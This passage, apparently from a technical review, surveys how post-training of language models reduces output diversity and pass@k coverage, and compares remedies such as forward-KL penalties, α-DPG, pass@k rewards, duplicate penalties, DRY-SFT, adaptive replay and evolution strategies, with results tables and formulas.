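On 150 general instructions, diversity fell to 68% of the base model's after SFT, 59% after DPO and 58% after RLVR. On 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers, the figures were 77%, 65% and 63%. SFT again caused the largest loss, but DPO removed more diversity than it did from Think, and RLVR did not restore any. These percentages are not directly comparable with Olmo 3's because the measures differ. The SFT loss may also come partly from the chat template, which Khoriaty and colleagues used for every model except the base.

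Liu's results for Zephyr and Tülu 3 showed that not all model families follow this order. No single training stage is always the main cause of lost variety, which fits the emphasis on data, although these models also differ in many other ways.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which models were trained by three methods to favour one side of everyday choices between cultural values, such as individual freedom and loyalty to a group. The experiment used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1. With each method, the favoured side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers, so one-sided data can narrow a model whichever of the three its developers use.

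As training continued, the models also became worse at arguing for the other side when explicitly told to. Often they could no longer recognize which of two answers matched the view the prompt described. After fine-tuning only on recognizing which answer expressed which view, the models regained much of their ability to take the other side, and their ordinary answers changed little. The questions were about values, so they had no correct answer to cover.

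## Training methods meant to preserve or restore coverage

Of the remedies for lost coverage already discussed, averaging an early and a late checkpoint helps after fine-tuning, Soft Preference Learning helps on some hard problems, and gating or anchoring individual problems limits the damage from RLVR. Researchers have also changed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, rewarded samples as a group, trained on more varied answers and replaced the usual optimizer. Most of these methods reach higher coverage than ordinary RLVR. Evidence that they beat the starting model is more mixed, and a well-chosen temperature might account for part of the gain.

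### Two directions of the KL penalty

The usual KL penalty, known as reverse KL, averages over the answers that the trained model gives. Forward KL averages over the answers that the starting model gives. If π is the trained model and π_ref the starting model, then:

reverse KL = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

forward KL = Σ π_ref(y) · log[π_ref(y) / π(y)]

Suppose the starting model solves a problem by method A 90% of the time and by method B 10% of the time. The table shows both penalties as training makes B rarer:

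| Share of B after training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 0.11 | infinite |

Reverse KL never exceeds 0.11, because a method that the trained model has stopped using drops out of the average. A modest reward can outweigh this small penalty. Forward KL always gives B a weight of 10%, so its penalty grows without limit as B disappears.

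However, forward KL penalizes errors less than reverse KL does. Suppose the target is the filtered model, which gives only correct answers, in their original proportions. A model that keeps those proportions but is wrong 30% of the time has a forward KL of only 0.36 but an infinite reverse KL. Training with forward KL therefore tends to keep more solutions but also more mistakes.

### Forward KL on SQL and mathematics

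*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPH-RL, a training method built around forward KL. The starting model first attempts every training problem eight times, which separates the problems it nearly always solves from the rest. Training on the harder problems uses ordinary rewards and no KL penalty. Training on the easy ones uses only a forward KL penalty, computed from the starting model's stored correct answers. In effect, this keeps training the model on solutions it could already produce. A second version replaces forward KL with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the starting model and the model being trained with the average of the two.

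In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to write database queries in SQL. Bird is the benchmark it trained for, and Spider tests the same skill on different data. The single answers are at temperature zero:

| Training | Bird, 1 answer | Bird, 16 samples | Spider, 1 answer | Spider, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
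| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

DPH-RL improved on GRPO in every column but did not restore coverage to the starting model's level. Forward and reverse KL gave almost the same results on Bird. Forward KL did better on Spider, and its advantage was larger outside SQL. On six sets of mathematics problems, with 8 to 64 samples per problem, the starting model's average coverage was 60.4%. SQL training with GRPO lowered it to 52.4%, and adding reverse KL lowered it further, to 48.5%. With forward KL, it was 61.0%.

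Part of the benefit may come from excluding easy problems from the reward, as Bayesian gating also does. That exclusion was almost the only change left when the Jensen–Shannon penalty had a weight of only 0.01. Coverage with 16 samples was then 68.1% on Bird and 80.8% on Spider, compared with 69.0% and 76.7% for DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Increasing the weight to 0.2 raised coverage to 72.4% and 84.1%. Practising old answers through the penalty therefore seems to account for all of the gain over DAPO on Bird and about half of it on Spider.

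The amount of practice controls the balance between accuracy and coverage. When Li, Zhou and colleagues applied both the reward and the penalty to every problem, coverage with 16 samples on Bird rose above the starting model's, to 76.6%, but accuracy fell below GRPO's, to 57.4%. As a compromise, they recommend practising only the problems that the starting model solved in all eight attempts. These problems made up 8% of the data, and practising only them gave 61.4% accuracy and 73.5% coverage.

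Training on mathematics gave less consistent results. The averages cover seven benchmarks with 8 to 64 samples per problem:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | DPH-RL, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 51.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.4% |

Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen's average coverage, so there was no average loss for DPH-RL to prevent, but DPH-RL raised it further. On the 2025 AIME competition, GRPO lowered Qwen's coverage from 56.7% to 50.0%, and the forward-KL version of DPH-RL also gave 50.0%.

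DPH-RL did less well in a later test by Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), who trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*. DPH-RL's average coverage with eight samples was 45.1% for the smaller model and 58.1% for the larger, compared with 45.4% and 60.2% for GRPO. They used DPH-RL as a baseline for their own method, and eight samples are too few to show most losses of rare solutions. Still, the result suggests that DPH-RL's gains may not carry over to other models without further tuning.

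### A reward that favours neglected proofs

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, train a model directly towards the filtered model. Let p(y) be the filtered model's probability for an answer and π(y) the current model's. Their method, α-DPG, gives each sampled answer this reward, up to a maximum of 10:

reward = (p(y) / π(y))^(1−α) − 1

The filtered model never gives a wrong answer, so p(y) is zero for wrong answers and their reward is −1. α determines how much more reward a neglected correct answer gets than a common one. Suppose the filtered model writes proof A 90% of the time and proof B 10% of the time, while the current model writes A 45% of the time, B 1% of the time, and wrong proofs otherwise. The ratio p/π is 2 for A and 10 for B. With α = 0.25, the reward is 0.68 for A and 4.62 for B. With α = 0.999, both rewards are almost 0, so the reward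 depends almost entirely on whether the answer is correct, as in ordinary RLVR.

The method minimizes forward KL at α = 0 and approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1. Intermediate values balance keeping more solutions against making fewer mistakes.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean. They trained it on about 10,000 theorems known to be provable and tested it on 200 others, with 256 samples each. With one sample, the GRPO-trained model was far more accurate than the starting model, but the starting model had overtaken it by 16 samples. For one theorem, the 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO-trained model were identical.

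With α = 0.25, the model had the highest coverage of any method at 256 samples. It was much more accurate than the starting model, though less accurate than GRPO. With α = 0.999, it matched or beat GRPO at most sample counts. Lucky guesses rarely pass a proof assistant, so this is better evidence that training preserved solutions than a similar result on AIME would be. But it comes from one model and one set of theorems.

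The same experiment suggests that reverse KL does not always lower coverage. A reverse KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 improved accuracy and left coverage about the same, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that a weight of 0.001 lowered coverage. The difference fits GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the size of the penalty matters more than its direction, although the models and tasks also differed. Setting α = 0.25 still did better than the 0.1 penalty.

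### Rewarding samples as a group

Ordinary RLVR rewards every correct sample, even if other samples also solved the same problem. A pass@k objective instead rewards the model when at least one of k samples is correct. According to *Don't Repeat Yourself*, *Pass@k Training* (2025), by Zhipeng Chen and colleagues, rewards a whole group of samples in this way.

Walder and Karkhanis's *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives each sample credit for its own contribution. The model draws n samples, and the method considers every possible group of k among them. A sample's credit is the share of groups that succeed only because of that sample. If c of the n samples are correct, each correct one gets:

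credit = C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k)

The numerator counts the groups in which all the other samples fail. With eight samples and groups of four, a correct sample gets a credit of 0.50 if it is the only one, 0.29 if there are two, and 0.06 if there are four. With six or more correct samples, none gets any credit, because every group of four contains at least two of them.

*Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (Yu, 2025) argues that coverage is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. On any one problem, the gradient of coverage equals the gradient of accuracy multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), the marginal value on which Bayesian gating is based. Training for coverage instead of accuracy therefore changes the size of each problem's gradient but not its direction.

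According to Yu, when the success rate is close to zero, the multiplier is large, but the model usually draws no correct sample, so there is nothing to multiply. When the success rate is close to 1, the multiplier is almost zero and learning stops. Yu also shows that coverage and accuracy converge as a model concentrates on one successful method, which makes the extra samples redundant. Yu therefore recommends rewarding exploration directly.

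The algebra is correct for a single problem, but the multiplier differs between problems. With k = 16, it is 13.8 for a problem with a success rate of 1% and practically zero for one with a rate of 90%. Training on both problems for coverage would focus on the harder one, whereas training for accuracy would weight them equally. The combined update for coverage can therefore point in a different direction from the one for accuracy.

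Learning little from easy problems may also be an advantage, since updates on them seem to cause much of the lost coverage. Ordinary GRPO also has difficulty with success rates near zero. Yu's paper is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much these difficulties matter in practice.

### Penalizing near-duplicate programs

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k: Redundancy-Aware RLVR for Multi-Sample Code Generation*, compared these objectives on programming problems. They also tried penalizing similar programs directly, measuring similarity with JPlag, a code plagiarism detector that largely ignores changes such as renamed variables.

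The method adds the average dissimilarity within a group of samples to the reward for correctness. Each program's reward increases with how much it raises that average, so a near-copy of another program receives a smaller reward.

They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three programming benchmarks and drew 200 samples per test problem. The table gives the average change from the starting models, in percentage points for the first three columns:

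| Reward | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +9.5 | +11.5 | +10.6 | −0.05 |
| Pass@k, one group | +4.5 | +11.3 | +12.4 | +0.12 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | +7.2 | +14.9 | +15.5 | +0.08 |
| Correctness and duplicate penalty | +16.4 | +19.7 | +17.3 | +0.30 |

Both pass@k objectives produced a smaller gain in accuracy but higher coverage with 100 samples. Kruszewski and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in Lean, where pass@k training improved coverage but left accuracy close to the starting model's. These results count against the strongest form of Yu's objection, because changing the objective did change what the models learned.

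The duplicate penalty had the best average in every column. Its large gain in accuracy is surprising, because the extra reward is unrelated to correctness. On MBPP, the penalized Qwen3-8B reached 90.0% accuracy with one sample, while its programs had an average dissimilarity of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. MBPP's tasks are short and often have only a few natural solutions, so such high dissimilarity may partly reflect unnecessary code. But Le Bronnec and colleagues report that the gains do not depend on superficial variation. Stricter tests would also help check the accuracy, because MBPP's few tests per task may accept some wrong programs.

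Ordinary RLVR also raised coverage with 100 samples by more than ten points in this experiment. The results therefore show that other rewards can improve coverage further, but they are weaker evidence that those rewards can restore coverage after it has collapsed.

### Fine-tuning on deliberately varied answers

Training data can also be made more varied without checking whether the solutions are correct. *Don't Repeat Yourself* uses a method called DRY-SFT, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes five solutions to each programming problem, one after another. From the second solution onwards, the prompt contains all the earlier ones and asks for a different algorithm or approach. DRY-SFT then removes the earlier solutions from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on each solution as if the model had written it independently.

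As a control, they had the model write five independent solutions to each problem and fine-tuned it in the same way. The table gives accuracy with one sample and coverage with 100, all at a temperature of 0.8:

| Benchmark | 1 sample, before | 1 sample, after | 100 samples, before | 100 samples, after | Control's change with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% | +0.7 points |
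| MBPP+ | 66.5% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 87.4% | +1.8 points |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 63.2% | −3.4 points |

DRY-SFT raised coverage by 11 to 13 points. The control, which also fine-tuned the model on its own answers, changed coverage little or lowered it, so the gain came from the variety of the examples. After DRY-SFT, correct programs also differed more in structure. The model could already write these alternatives when it saw its earlier answers, and fine-tuning made it write them without seeing those answers. PlanSearch produced similar variety through prompts alone, but it has to repeat the prompting for every new problem.

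In the main experiment, the model was trained on its own answers to the test problems, without information about which answers were correct. Training on the test problems could have raised coverage on them, so the researchers repeated the experiment, training on half the problems and testing on the other half. Coverage still rose, from 88.8% to 95.6% on HumanEval+ and from 52.3% to 69.6% on DS-1000.

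Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, most on DS-1000, which tests data-science code. Writing fewer alternatives reduced the loss. In separate runs on DS-1000, writing two solutions per problem lowered accuracy by 4.6 points and writing ten lowered it by 7.4, and coverage was no better with ten than with two. Discarding failed solutions before fine-tuning also helps where tests are available. In the half-and-half experiment, this raised accuracy by one to two points and either left coverage about the same or improved it.

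Across nine open models, DRY-SFT raised coverage most for those whose correct programs were most alike beforehand. The six models with the least varied programs gained between 2.8 and 21.5 points on HumanEval+, but coverage fell for some of the others. A quick measurement of variety could therefore help a developer decide whether to try the method.

### Replaying solutions the model used to write

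Li, Galhotra and Cardie also attribute the loss of solutions in RLVR to small groups of samples. They simulated a model with 300 possible answers, including two sets of correct ones, to show the effect of chance. In 832 of 900 runs, one of the correct sets became so rare that a group of samples would contain fewer than one answer from it on average. Only 2.6% of those sets recovered within the next 200 updates.

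Their remedy, targeted adaptive replay (TAR), keeps a store of correct answers. Before training, the starting model makes 128 attempts at each problem, and TAR keeps up to three correct solutions that differ as much as possible in meaning. During GRPO, it fine-tunes the model on a stored solution only if that solution has become less likely than it was under the starting model. The weight grows with the loss:

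weight = 1 − exp(−average fall in log-probability per token)

A fall of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.10, and a fall of 1 gives 0.63. TAR also concentrates each correction on the tokens that have lost the most probability.

The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with one sample and then with eight:

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.9%, 44.2% | 36.7%, 59.9% |
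| GRPO | 24.8%, 45.4% | 37.9%, 60.2% |
| GRPO with constant replay | 21.7%, 45.3% | 37.6%, 59.3% |
| TAR | 24.9%, 46.9% | 41.2%, 61.1% |

TAR had the highest averages, and the comparison with constant replay suggests that the timing of replay matters. But the gain in coverage over GRPO is small and comes mostly from AMC 2023, a competition set where each problem is worth 2.5 points. With TAR, the smaller model solved three more AMC problems than it did with GRPO, and the larger model solved two more. Without that benchmark, TAR's average lead over GRPO with eight samples would be about 0.3 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger.

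TAR kept the starting model's correct solutions likely, as its designers intended. Li, Galhotra and Cardie counted a solution as forgotten if its probability had fallen at least tenfold. By this measure, models trained with TAR forgot no more than 4% of those solutions, even on unseen problems, while models trained with GRPO forgot far more. However, the probability of one exact text does not measure coverage, because a model can forget a particular wording and still solve the problem.

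The argument about small groups may also help explain DPH-RL's results. Its forward KL penalty uses stored answers, so it can correct the model even when a solution no longer appears among new samples, which a reverse KL penalty computed only on current samples can't do. But α-DPG learns only from current samples and still gained coverage by moving towards forward KL, so the direction of the penalty and the use of stored answers may both help.

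### Evolution strategies instead of GRPO

GRPO calculates how each weight affects the probability of a sampled answer. Evolution strategies work without that calculation. They add random noise to all the model's weights to make a population of slightly different copies, then score each copy on training problems. The update moves the original weights towards the noise that did well:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (standardized score × noise)

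Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared this method with GRPO at equal computing cost, using 32 noisy copies for each update. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks, including GSM8K itself. A fourth model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, trained on harder mathematics and took four mathematics tests. The table shows average accuracy with one sample, then coverage with 32:

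| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0%, 80.2% | 42.9%, 79.9% | 41.5%, 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1%, 78.6% | 47.1%, 77.0% | 45.9%, 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1%, 83.0% | 61.0%, 81.5% | 59.6%, 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7%, 77.4% | 52.9%, 78.0% | 49.9%, 78.9% |

Evolution strategies had the highest coverage for every model but always gained less accuracy than GRPO. For the largest model, accuracy fell by half a point and coverage rose by 0.1. A method that barely changes a model's performance will also preserve its coverage, so the largest model's result is weak support for evolution strategies.

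Guessing also affects the averages. GPQA, one of the six tasks, has four options per question, so random guesses would find the right answer to almost every question within 32 attempts. It accounted for nearly half of the Llama model's gain in coverage over its starting point. On MBPP, where the answers are programs and harder to guess, Llama's coverage was 83.7% before training, 79.8% after GRPO and 84.1% after evolution strategies. For the two Qwen models trained on GSM8K, the methods were within half a point of each other on that benchmark.

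Ba and colleagues attribute the result to variety within the population. Suppose one copy solves a problem 10% of the time and another 50% of the time. Taking one sample from each gives a 55% chance of at least one correct answer, compared with 51% for two samples from a single model that succeeds 30% of the time. But a user gets only the final model. They prove that the advantage carries over if the final model's success rates stay close enough to those of a mixture that favours the better copies. Whether this holds in real training remains uncertain.

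The two methods can also be used one after the other. On harder mathematics, evolution strategies followed by GRPO gave 52.3% accuracy, close to GRPO's 52.9%, and 79.2% coverage, the highest in that group. But the same order lowered Llama's coverage to 76.5%, below that of GRPO alone, so the combination does not reliably improve coverage.

### Accuracy, model size and temperature

The table shows each method's effect on accuracy and coverage, in percentage points. The tasks and sample counts differ, so the methods cannot be ranked by the size of their gains.

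| Method | Parameters | 1 sample, compared with ordinary RLVR | Many samples, compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPH-RL, forward KL, on Bird | 8 billion | +1.9 | −3.4 (16 samples) |
| α-DPG with α = 0.25 | 7 billion | lower | higher (256 samples) |
| Walder and Karkhanis | 4 to 8 billion | −2.3 | +15.5 (100 samples) |
| Duplicate penalty | 4 to 8 billion | +6.9 | +17.3 (100 samples) |
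| DRY-SFT on HumanEval+ | 4 billion | not compared; 2.2 below the starting model | +10.8 (100 samples) |
| TAR | 1.5 billion | +3.3 | +1.2 (8 samples) |
| Evolution strategies | 7 billion | −1.4 | +0.1 (32 samples) |

Methods that raised coverage usually lost some accuracy, but the duplicate penalty and TAR improved both, as did DPH-RL compared with GRPO. DRY-SFT was less accurate than its starting model with one sample but overtook it after two or three.

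All these comparisons use models with at most 8 billion parameters. Li, Zhou and colleagues also applied DPH-RL to a 32-billion-parameter SQL model and reported record accuracy on Bird for an open model. That accuracy is for single answers, so it doesn't show whether the gains in coverage hold at that size.

Comparing methods at a fixed temperature can make a remedy look better than it is, because it puts a more confident baseline at a disadvantage. Only the DRY-SFT study sweeps the baseline's temperature in its main results. It tested the original Qwen model on HumanEval+ at 12 temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0. The model's coverage with 100 samples peaked at 91.0% at a temperature of 2.6 and fell steeply near 3.0.

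Tuning the baseline therefore reduced DRY-SFT's lead from 10.8 points to 5.0, and the confidence intervals overlapped. DRY-SFT stayed at its original temperature of 0.8, so tuning its temperature might have raised its score too. Its correct programs were still more varied in structure than the original model's at any temperature tested. If temperature can account for about half of an 11-point gain, gains of one or two points, like those of TAR and evolution strategies, could disappear with a tuned baseline.
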